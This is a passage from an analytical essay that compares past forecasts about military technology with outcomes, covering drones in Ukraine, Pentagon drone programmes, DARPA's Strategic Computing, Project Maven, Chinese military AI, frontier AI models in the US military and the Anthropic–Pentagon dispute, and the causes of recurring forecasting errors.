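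The sceptics had not closely considered a drone so cheap that its survival hardly mattered. From 2023 both armies used first-person-view (FPV) drones in large numbers. These are small racing quadcopters that carry an explosive and cost roughly $500 each. A pilot wearing video goggles flies the drone into its target. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated that between 60 and 80 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets, and that most of those that hit an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. They still credited small drones with 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

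Both findings can be true because the drones are cheap, at about $500 each. If 20 to 40 percent of them reach their targets, each hit takes an average of two and a half to five drones, which cost $1,250 to $2,500. Even if destroying a tank takes five hits, the attacker spends at most about $12,500 to destroy a vehicle worth millions. Aquila would have been worth its price only if it could return from its mission and fly again.

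### Ukraine's drone war in numbers

In 2025 Roman Kostenko, a senior member of Ukraine's parliament, said drones caused about 70 percent of all casualties on both sides. President Zelensky said in January 2026 that drones were destroying more than 80 percent of Russian targets, and that Ukraine had video of nearly 820,000 hits during 2025. These figures probably exaggerate what drones add. Ukrainian units earn points for filmed hits and can exchange the points for more equipment, so drone crews have a strong incentive to record their successes, while artillery crews often cannot see what they hit. Ukraine also turned to drones partly because it was short of shells. With more shells, artillery would have caused some of the same casualties. But even if drones' true share is only half, no other single weapon is likely to have caused many more casualties.

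Drone production has grown sharply. In 2023 RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, or 375,000 a month. Roblin (2026) writes in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that Ukraine and Russia now each build many millions a year, mostly from cheap Chinese parts.

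Jamming, the main countermeasure, cuts the radio link between pilot and drone and accounts for many of the failures in RUSI's figures. Both sides responded by changing frequencies, sometimes every few weeks. From 2024 Russia also used drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unreels behind them, which no jammer can affect, and Ukraine followed. The fibre adds weight, can snag and limits the range, usually to between 10 and 20 kilometres. Other drones use AI software to steer themselves over the last few hundred metres if they lose the signal.

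Russia's larger Shahed drones fly hundreds of kilometres to hit cities and power stations. Ukraine defends against them with guns, missiles, jamming and, increasingly, other drones. An interceptor drone costs a few thousand dollars, compared with several tens of thousands for a Shahed and about $4 million for a Patriot missile, so interceptor drones have reversed the attacker's earlier cost advantage. Russia still launched more than 50,000 long-range drones in 2025, some of them decoys. Ukraine reported stopping roughly four in five, which would mean about 10,000 got through.

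### What drones changed

Drones have made it very dangerous to move near the front. By 2025 vehicles were at risk 15 kilometres or more behind the line, so soldiers on both sides often walked the last stretch in twos and threes, and the wounded could wait days for evacuation. Large armoured attacks became rare because each side could see the other's vehicles gathering. Ukraine had almost no warships, but its explosive drone boats, together with missiles, forced most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea. This is good evidence that drones can help a weaker country, at least at sea.

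Drones have not made attacking easier and, if anything, have helped the defender. Russia captured less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025, with very heavy loss of life, and Ukraine's offensives with drones did no better after 2022. Infantry still have to take a trench and stay in it, so drones have not replaced close combat. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 2023 that losses in Ukraine were well within the range of earlier wars, noting that Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of the year. He was writing before FPV drones reached their present numbers, so his figures are weaker evidence about the war since then. His broader argument, that well-dispersed and well-hidden troops can survive new weapons, fits the stalemate fairly well.

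Calcara and his colleagues were therefore right to reject two of the three claims, at least on land, and partly right to reject the third. They were also right that finding and hiding would determine how much drones achieved. But a reader who used their title as a guide to what to buy would have made a serious mistake.

### Replicator and what followed

The Pentagon drew a lesson about purchases. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a programme to put "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous drones into service within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. It was a rare military forecast with both a number and a date. The Pentagon planned to spend $1 billion on the programme in its first two years (Robertson, 2024, *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*). By August 2024 it had signed contracts for 30 hardware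 and software projects (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator*). A month later it chose defence against small drones as the programme's next stage (Albon, 2024, *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon’s Replicator buying push*). By the deadline in August 2025, the armed forces had reportedly received hundreds of drones, not thousands.

The next programme, Drone Dominance, began in 2025 with a far higher target: buying more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, mostly one-way attack drones. Manufacturers compete in trials called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the drones, and the winners get orders. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports orders for about 30,000 drones after the first trial and plans for about 60,000 more after the second. The drones' range has improved. Only 24 percent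 flew 10 kilometres in the first trial, while all 11 models in the second trial's long-distance test flew 15.

The winners of the first trial were supposed to finish delivering their drones within four and a half months. After more than five, Roblin found on the programme's public tracker that 13,440 drones had arrived out of 22,320 on order, a lower total than Harper's, and that only three of the 11 companies had finished. At the rate Ukraine planned to buy drones in 2025, 13,440 is about one day's supply. American law bars the military from using Chinese parts, and Roblin thinks a shortage of approved motors, batteries and chips is the most likely cause of the delay. Officials expected the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade suppliers to expand. The Army is also turning depots that once made tank parts and shells into drone factories, according to *Army’s big drone ambition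 runs into the hard part* (Judson, 2025).

By 13 August 2026, the United States had lost 45 Reapers in the war with Iran, about a quarter of its fleet, at $30 million to $50 million each. DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that the Air Force now wants at least 180 replacements at about $10 million each, before sensors and weapons, and will accept a less capable aircraft to get them. The losses show that even an uncrewed aircraft can be too expensive to lose, and they bear out what Calcara and his colleagues said about slow, visible drones.

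The Pentagon has sent American forces in the Middle East more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 24,000 counter-drone systems this year, as part of about $782 million in spending. The announcement, reprinted in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), says these weapons are "flipping the battlefield cost-exchange ratio firmly in favor of the United States" but gives no losses or results to support this. The deliveries included about 18 counter-drone systems for every attack drone, which implies a more cautious forecast for that region.

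On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. He named the project after the battle of Agincourt in 1415, where English longbows beat a larger French army, though France went on to win the war, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo, dated 30 November, sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to reach its first operational capability. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

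## Military AI: what was promised and what was delivered, 1983 to 2026

The AI software that steers some of Ukraine's drones does a narrow job, much less than the Pentagon promised in 1983. That year, *Strategic Computing*, a plan from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, proposed building computers within about a decade that could see, plan and understand speech. It named three military uses for them and gave dates and figures, so it is one of the few early forecasts about military AI that we can check against results.

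### Three applications and a billion dollars

DARPA wanted machines that could adapt on the spot, and it illustrated the need with a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. In a recent war, enemy aircraft had approached the radar in groups of four and then split up in four directions. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it lost all four. The fix was simple, but engineers had to program it at home and fly it to the front, which took several days.

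One of the three applications was a robot vehicle that could scout up to 50 kilometres across country, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The Pilot's Associate would monitor a fighter's systems, warn of faults and help the pilot change plans. A battle management system for an aircraft carrier group would suggest what the enemy intended, simulate possible responses and draft orders for the one the commander chose.

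These promises were partly a way to sell the programme. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed Congress would not pay for research without a visible military product. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Robert Kahn, who had conceived the programme, thought it foolish to name products so far in advance. Many in Congress saw the programme as the American answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build intelligent computers.

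The timetable for the vehicle was more optimistic than the experts wanted. Clinton Kelly, who managed the project, asked computer vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable. According to Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), he found their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent". After the researchers objected, Kelly settled for dates that he considered too easy and they considered too hard.

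DARPA budgeted $295 million for the first three years. It put the cost of the first five at about $600 million in the plan's summary and about $500 million in a later chapter. By 1993 it had spent just over $1 billion. The results were very uneven:

| Goal in the 1983 plan | Fiscal year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise 100 words in a noisy cockpit | 1986 | By 1987 pilots were testing a 200-word system in F-16 fighters |
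| Recognise simple terrain and crude objects | 1986 | The vehicle followed roads, but changes in the light confused it |
| Recognise 1,000 spoken words | 1988 | A system did this by 1987, but took ten times as long as the speaker |
| Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | 1988 | In 1987 the vehicle drove across country with a digital map |
| Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | 1992 | DARPA had cancelled the vehicle four years earlier |

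Roland and Shiman judge that the work on speech and language met or exceeded its goals. They consider the programme's two greatest disappointments to be vision and expert systems, which are programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from human specialists.

### A vehicle that passed its tests

The vehicle needed much faster computers. DARPA described a laboratory robot that took 15 minutes to analyse the scene each time it moved a metre down a corridor. At 60 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so the same analysis would have to run 15,000 times faster, and open country is harder to interpret than a corridor. DARPA estimated the computing power required at 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second in the plan's section on the vehicle, but at a trillion in the section on vision.

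The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle, an eight-wheeled box three metres high. In May 1985 it drove about a kilometre along a road near Denver at walking pace. By November 1987 it could average 14 kilometres an hour, reach 20, and steer around plastic dustbins at up to 8. In the summer of 1987 it also drove across country, around gullies and bushes, on a route its software had chosen.

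The vehicle met the requirements of each public demonstration, but these successes were a poor guide to how it would perform elsewhere. Shadows, road repairs and low sun glittering on the tarmac confused its cameras. Its engineers were always preparing for the next demonstration, so they chose software that suited the test track. One obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads and couldn't be used in a car park. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that the project was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones soon after the 1987 demonstration and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The Army had shown little interest in it, and one officer objected that it was huge, slow and white.

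Carnegie Mellon kept working on its own research vehicles with DARPA money. One of them, Navlab II, later reached 62 miles an hour on a highway, so the 1983 speed target was achievable on a good road within about a decade. But the vehicle used a neural network, the technology that had divided *STAR 21*'s forecasters and that, according to Roland and Shiman, Strategic Computing had discounted.

### The pilot's assistant

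Two teams of companies worked on the Pilot's Associate from 1986. They paid half the cost, hoping the work would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter. In March 1988 Lockheed's team demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit. The software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. But the computing for a 30-minute flight took three hours.

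That was less of a failure than it sounds, because the developers had planned on faster computers arriving around 1990. Good Science Project reports that by 1993 the programme's leaders thought small computers could run such a system in real time. The Air Force was pleased enough to aim for a version that could fly within three years. A second demonstration followed in November 1989, but by about 1991 it was clear that the Associate would not be finished. DARPA forecast computing power well but was wrong to expect a combat assistant to follow on schedule.

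The idea has returned in a more ambitious form, with AI flying the aircraft. In late 2025, software aboard the experimental X-62A jet detected and evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile (*Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile*, Defense One, 2026). In eight other flights, an AI agent used a real sensor to intercept a live target 27 times, according to the company account *AI Agent Flies Fighter Jet Using On-Board Sensors*. Both results come from test flights, where no enemy was trying to deceive the software.

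### Ninety minutes instead of fifteen hours

The Navy got the most from Strategic Computing. DARPA planned five expert systems for the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. It set up a test room near the operations centre, supplied it with the same data the staff received, and let naval officers criticise each version. One system, FRESH, tracked which ships were ready and helped to assign them. By 1987 it was doing in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely.

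A related system went to sea on the carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. The Navy found it useful, though it could not keep up with events. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they wrote it using false data and guessed what the real data looked like.

Roland and Shiman conclude that battle management succeeded, because it gave the Navy two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis. Those systems did much less than the plan had described. FRESH worked out which ships were available, whereas DARPA had wanted software that would infer an enemy's intentions and recommend how to fight. The saving of more than 13 hours is good evidence that the staff benefited, but little evidence of military value, because nobody tested whether the fleet would have fought better.

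### Did DART repay the investment?

The best-known claim for the programme concerns a later tool, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which helped American planners schedule the movement of troops and cargo for the Gulf War of 1991. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and took hours to produce plans that had previously taken weeks.

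They also report DARPA's statement that DART alone more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI. Roland and Shiman report a smaller claim, that DART is "said to have" justified what Strategic Computing spent on AI. Neither claim comes with a calculation. Checking either one would require knowing how many ships and flights DART saved, what they cost, and what the planners would have done without it.

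DARPA had an obvious interest in the claim. The system was also new, and its developers did not finish their final description, Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, until December 1992, almost two years after the war. The claim could still be true, because moving half a million people and their equipment to the Gulf cost billions of dollars, and even a small improvement could have been worth a great deal. But the evidence supports only the weaker claim that DART made planning much faster.

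Faster scheduling did not solve the wider problem either. Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning* summarises a paper that calls checking deployment plans against the readiness of the units involved a "massive, latent data undertaking" and proposes using AI to do it.

### Project Maven

By 2017 neural networks could recognise objects in photographs, and American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In April that year Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up Project Maven to apply the networks to the video, beginning with footage from the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The team aimed to have its first algorithms in use by the end of the year. It met that deadline, so its forecast of what was feasible was accurate.

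Google, an early contractor on Maven, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of its employees protested. Other companies, chiefly the software firm Palantir, turned Maven into a much broader system. It now combines images, radar and other data on one map, and helps staff choose targets and pass them to the units that will attack.

The most detailed public figures on Maven's performance come from Katrina Manson's Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), which describes its use by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and less than 30 percent for Maven in snow. But an officer using Maven could approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Central Command, which runs American operations in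 the Middle East, used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in February 2024. When it tried software that recommended which weapon to use or what to attack first, the recommendations were often worse than what people proposed.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched the output of a targeting staff that had numbered more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of that reduction in staff must come from better networks and digital maps, which would have helped even without AI.

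These numbers measure speed and staffing, not how many strikes hit their intended targets or whether faster targeting changed the course of a campaign. A faster staff is most useful to an army with plenty of munitions and good information about where to fire them.

The corps has operators and software engineers work together, which resembles the approach that worked at Pearl Harbor in the 1980s. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends that other commands do the same.

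### Ready by 2025

Work also helped lead the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its *Final Report* (2021), the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself in the AI era, and urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. That meant every part of the armed forces would have the digital infrastructure for AI, have people with basic digital skills, and use AI in its training and operations. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development.

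The Pentagon had done some of this by the deadline. In 2022 it opened a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to bring its scattered efforts together. In July 2025 the office signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.

Funding and staffing lagged behind. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2025, less than a quarter of the commission's figure, though the two figures may not cover the same spending. In December 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon had not defined who belonged to its AI workforce, so it could not determine how many AI staff it had or needed.

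Access to data was also a problem. In 2026 CSET was still recommending that the Pentagon make the necessary data digitally available to AI systems that support commanders' decisions. Hegseth had given the AI office authority to deal with this in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, a few days after the end of 2025, the commission's target year.

The commission set no test for being "AI-ready", so a strict score is impossible. The Pentagon clearly had access to capable models by 2025, mainly because companies had built them for civilian customers. It had made less progress with the data and skilled staff that only it could supply.

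### China's "intelligentized" war

Chinese military writers describe three stages of modern war. In the first, mechanized forces depend on engines and firepower. In the second, "informationized" forces depend on networks and precision weapons. In the third, "intelligentized" war, AI would speed up decisions and control large numbers of uncrewed weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the analyst Elsa Kania described Chinese discussions of a point at which combat would become too fast for human minds to follow.

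In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. They estimated that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the United States. The estimate rests on public records, which leave out secret work.

Chinese defence specialists also have doubts about military AI. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed 59 of their articles and found worries about poor data, vulnerable networks and a lack of realistic testing. These worries are credible because Chinese authors have little to gain professionally from criticising a leadership priority, though they may have been arguing for more money to fix the problems.

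Little is known about the results of China's military AI. Reuters reported in 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers said human planners would need 48 hours. The Navy's 90 minutes in 1987 was the same kind of evidence, but the Navy was using its system every day. In September 2025 China paraded uncrewed aircraft, submarines and robot dogs through Beijing, which showed that it could build them. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forecasts of intelligentized war remain untested.

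### Frontier models in the American military

How much the United States spends on military AI depends on what one counts. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal year 2026, the first year autonomy had its own budget line. Of that, $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft and about $1.2 billion was for software. The four contracts of July 2025 were for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Together they were worth at most $800 million, less than a thousandth of the annual defence budget of about $1 trillion.

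That looks like a hedge if it is read as a forecast, but the price of a model is a poor guide to how much the Pentagon values it, because investors and civilian customers have paid for most of its development. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 is better evidence. In it, he told the Pentagon to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, which suggests he expected even a short delay to matter.

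GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini and added models from OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon counted more than a million users within about two months. Most of the uses it described were office tasks, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and doing research. A user count shows that people find a tool worth trying, but it doesn't measure how much time the tool saves them or how often its answers mislead them.

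Some uses are much closer to combat. Anthropic's model Claude was running on classified networks through Palantir's software. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Public reports don't show whether Claude made those strikes more accurate or effective. Commanders evidently thought it useful enough to rely on in a war, which is stronger evidence of its value than a purchase, but they could still be wrong.

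### The dispute with Anthropic

By the time those strikes began, the government had ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused any restrictions beyond those in law. Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Anthropic replied that the threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

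On 27 February President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace them. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company sued.

The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported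 in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute is good evidence that the American government wants control over frontier models as well as access to them. The government gave up one of the best models rather than let a supplier limit its use. The threat to compel Anthropic and the six months allowed to phase out Claude also suggest that the model had become hard to remove.

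It is weaker evidence of how much the government values such models. OpenAI, Google and xAI were offering substitutes, so losing Claude hurt the Pentagon much less than losing every frontier model would have. Nobody knows what the Pentagon would have conceded to a company with no rivals. Political hostility between the administration and Anthropic may also have influenced the decision, as the California court's finding of retaliation implies. The appeals court ruled on whether the designation was lawful, which did not require it to decide whether Claude helps to win battles.

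### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

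Governments took the findings seriously. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The discovery concerns algorithms now in use, but the agency saw no immediate threat. According to the Financial Times, the work does not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

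Unlike most claims about military AI, this one concerns a result that a government agency has checked. It shows that commercial models can produce discoveries that intelligence services care about, and that governments will change their security plans in response. Two companies reached such results separately, so a foreign laboratory might do the same. That possibility alone would justify the rush to new standards, whatever the American government hopes to do with the discovery.

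The announcement does not show that anyone has read an enemy's messages. Breaking a code may require far more computing power or intercepted data than finding a flaw in its mathematics. The newer standards that protect against the flaw also existed before it was discovered, and both companies plan to adopt them in the first half of 2027. If an opponent switches as quickly, the United States will have little to exploit except messages already intercepted and stored.

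## Which errors recur, and what explains them

Forecasts about these weapons covered four questions: whether anyone could build the technology, when the forecaster's own side would have it, how much it would achieve, and what a rival would have. The comparison below groups 23 of these forecasts by question and sets them against what happened. In the last group, an overestimate means that the forecaster credited the rival with too much.

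| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | MAUD Committee, 1941 | A uranium bomb is practicable | It worked in 1945 | None |
| Existence | Lord Cherwell, 1943 | A long-range rocket is impossible | The V-2 reached Britain in 1944 | Under, completely |
| Existence | Admiral Leahy, 1945 | The atomic bomb will never go off | It went off that summer | Under, completely |
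| Existence | Five publications, 1991–2000 | 81 statements about land warfare in 2020 | Average score of 0.76 | Mostly right |
| Date | MAUD Committee, 1941 | Material for a bomb by the end of 1943 | July 1945 | Over, by a year and a half |
| Date | Vannevar Bush, 1945 | No 3,000-mile rocket for "many years" | In service in 1959 | Too vague to score |
| Date | Von Neumann's committee, 1954 | Intercontinental missile in five to six years | Five and a half years | None |
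| Date | DARPA, 1983 | Robot scout vehicle by 1992 | Cancelled in 1988 | Over, never arrived |
| Date | US Congress, 2000 | A third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 | None | Over, by 20 years or more |
| Date | Project Maven, 2017 | First algorithms in use that year | Met | None |
| Date | Replicator, 2023 | Thousands of drones within two years | Reportedly hundreds | Over, severalfold |
| Value | British defence committee, 1937 | Bombs kill 600,000 in 60 days | 60,000 in the whole war | Over, tenfold |
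| Value | American air planners, 1941–42 | Half of bombs land within 1,000 feet | About 20 percent | Over, two and a half times |
| Value | Percy Hobart, 1930s | Tanks win battles largely alone | The army added infantry in 1942 | Over, no measure |
| Value | US Navy war gamers, 1920s–30s | Carriers support the battleships | Carriers led the Pacific war | Under, no measure |
| Value | Hitler, 1943 | The V-2 could decide the war | About 2,750 deaths in Britain | Over, enormously |
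| Value | Maxwell Taylor, mid-1950s | Nuclear weapons let smaller divisions fight | The Army replaced them from 1961 | Over, untested in war |
| Value | US Army, 1999 | Information makes up for thin armour | Cancelled in 2009 | Over, untested as intended |
| Value | Calcara and colleagues, 2022 | Drones have not revolutionised war | Small drones did most damage in Ukraine by 2025 | Under, in part |
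| Rival | British Air Staff, 1939 | Nearly 10,000 tons on London in a fortnight | A much slower attack, spread over many months | Over, in the rate of bombing |
| Rival | General Groves, 1945 | Soviet bomb in up to 20 years | Four years | Under, fivefold |
| Rival | CIA, 1948 | Soviet bomb most probably in mid-1953 | August 1949 | Under, by four years |
| Rival | American agencies, 1960 | 50 to 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961 | Four | Over, 12 to 50 times |

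The cases comprise twelve overestimates, six underestimates, four forecasts that were right or mostly right, and one that nobody can score. These proportions mean little because the cases are famous. The cases are more useful for testing explanations, because a cause of bad forecasts should be present where forecasters went wrong and absent, or at least weaker, where they did well.

### Interest and desperation

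The military services' interests explain the disagreements among forecasters better than they explain the errors. In 1960 the services' forecasts of Soviet missile numbers differed roughly as their budget interests would suggest, but even the lowest was far too high. The British committee of 1937 was estimating the cost of compensation and had no interest in promoting bombers. It was still wrong by a factor of ten, although it relied on assumptions supplied by the Air Staff. Von Neumann's committee had an interest in the missile, yet it got the date right.

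According to Wes Hutto's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the Air Force took on drone missions after 2001 "only to a point" and deliberately chose aircraft that could also serve its traditional roles. Pilots' interest in protecting their jobs may therefore have affected which drones the service bought more than whether it bought any.

Desperation may make a government readier to gamble, but governments that aren't desperate make the same mistakes. Desperation could explain Hitler's faith in the V-2, and Kuo explains British armour in a similar way. But the United States was under no such pressure in 1999 and 2000, when the Army planned its 20-ton vehicles and Congress set its target for unmanned aircraft. And the German army was in trouble in the winter of 1941–42, yet it accepted a sober answer when it asked its scientists about atomic bombs.

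### Multiplying from thin data

Planners often reach a forecast by multiplying several uncertain figures. If each of four figures is 80 percent too high, the result is about 10.5 times too high (1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8). If two are too high and two are too low by the same factor, the errors cancel. A tenfold error therefore usually requires errors that run mostly in one direction, which caution can cause. For example, an official who must provide enough hospital beds has good reason to pick the more pessimistic figure at every step.

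British civil defence fits this explanation well, as does the forecast of 500 Soviet bombers, which was extrapolated from 28 aircraft seen over Moscow. The American air planners also extrapolated from little data, but they erred towards optimism and expected too much accuracy.

The MAUD Committee is the exception. It had just as little data, and its figures for uranium and cost were far too low, but its main conclusion, that a uranium bomb was feasible, did not depend on those figures. The 1937 committee's conclusion rested on its estimate, so an error in the estimate could make the conclusion wrong.

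### Parts that stood still, and old yardsticks

Forecasters often assume that one part of a system will improve while another stays the same. This explains four of the six underestimates. Cherwell assumed that rockets would go on burning solid fuel. Groves and the CIA treated the Soviet uranium supply as small and unlikely to grow. The sceptics of 2022 did not allow for how cheap drones could become. Bush judged future missiles as if they would carry the bomb of 1945.

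The opposite mistake is to assume that everything will improve as fast as computer chips. The National Defense Panel came close to making it in 1997, and the same assumption hurt the Future Combat Systems programme, because armour didn't get lighter as quickly as processors got faster. Kott and Perconti found information technologies much easier to forecast than physical ones, but called the reasons "far from obvious".

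A related explanation is that people treat a new tool as a better version of an old one. Leahy judged the atomic bomb by the standard of chemical explosives and expected too little. Dornberger specified the V-2 as an improved long-range gun, and German leaders expected too much of it. Naval officers saw the carrier as an aid to the battleship. This habit can make a forecast too low or too high. Hobart and Billy Mitchell made the opposite mistake of believing that a new weapon had made all the old ones irrelevant.

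### Opponents

Of these explanations, neglect of countermeasures fits the cases best, applying to five of the six overestimates of value. Shelters and evacuation saved British civilians, German fighters disrupted American bombing, and hidden guns stopped unsupported tanks. Taylor's divisions would have faced an enemy with nuclear weapons of its own. Future Combat Systems relied on finding the enemy first, but the enemy in Iraq hid among civilians. The V-2 is the exception, because it achieved little even though nobody could stop it in flight.

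In War on the Rocks' *Five Costs of Military Innovation*, Lena Andrews and Julia Macdonald warn that new capabilities bring new weaknesses. An uncrewed aircraft keeps its pilot out of danger but depends on satellites, relay stations and GPS signals, which an enemy can attack instead of the aircraft itself.

Forecasters can also overestimate countermeasures. Jamming and air defence destroyed most of Ukraine's drones in 2022, which made the drones look like a temporary advantage. Both armies then bought millions of them and found ways around the jammers.

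Assuming the worst about a rival explains the missile gap and the Air Staff's expectations for London, but not why American analysts expected the Soviet atomic bomb too late. Many of the same institutions were involved in the missile and bomb forecasts. Analysts may have underrated what the Soviet Union could build and overrated how much it would then buy, which would explain both mistakes. The MIRV case also fits, since American officials thought nobody could match their miniaturisation for a generation. These are only three or four cases, mostly about one country, but they are a reason to forecast a rival's abilities and its purchases separately.

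### Horowitz on money and organisation

A weapon that arrives on time may still be of little use until people have learned to fight with it. This problem is central to a theory of how military innovations spread, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz published in 2010. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of his book of the same name, explains that a state adopting a military innovation needs the money to buy or build the technology and armed forces that can make any changes in recruiting, training or operations it requires.

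Horowitz calls this adoption-capacity theory. A state that can't afford an innovation will look for an alternative, such as an ally that already has it. If the innovation requires the armed forces to change radically how they work, more money may not help, and fewer states will adopt it. Innovations that are both expensive and disruptive should therefore remain limited to a few states for a long time, while those that are cheap and easy to adopt should spread quickly and give the first user only a short lead. In a passage quoted in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz argues that these requirements influence both how quickly an innovation spreads and its "effect on international politics".

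The theory is about adoption, but it implies that anyone who counts only the time and money needed to buy a weapon will expect it to be useful too soon. The carrier *Langley* roughly tripled the number of aircraft it operated, mainly by changing how its crew worked. Japan could afford carriers but could not replace its trained airmen. Taylor's divisions reorganised before they had the vehicles and radios their new way of fighting required. The National Security Commission on AI wanted the Pentagon to be AI-ready by 2025, but although the models were available by then, the Pentagon still lacked the necessary data and staff.

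Reorganising also has drawbacks while it lasts. Writing in War on the Rocks, Andrews and Macdonald apply the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, an idea from business research. The loose structures and unusual careers that help an organisation find new methods tend to make it less reliable at carrying out familiar ones. They point out that a company loses money as a result, but an army may lose lives.

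The spread of small drones in Ukraine is harder to explain with Horowitz's theory. Two large armies, neither known for flexibility, made them central to the war within about two years. The drones were cheap and pilots could learn to fly them quickly, and Horowitz would expect both to help. The war also removed much of the resistance to adopting them. A peacetime forecaster would have had trouble judging how much each of these factors would matter.

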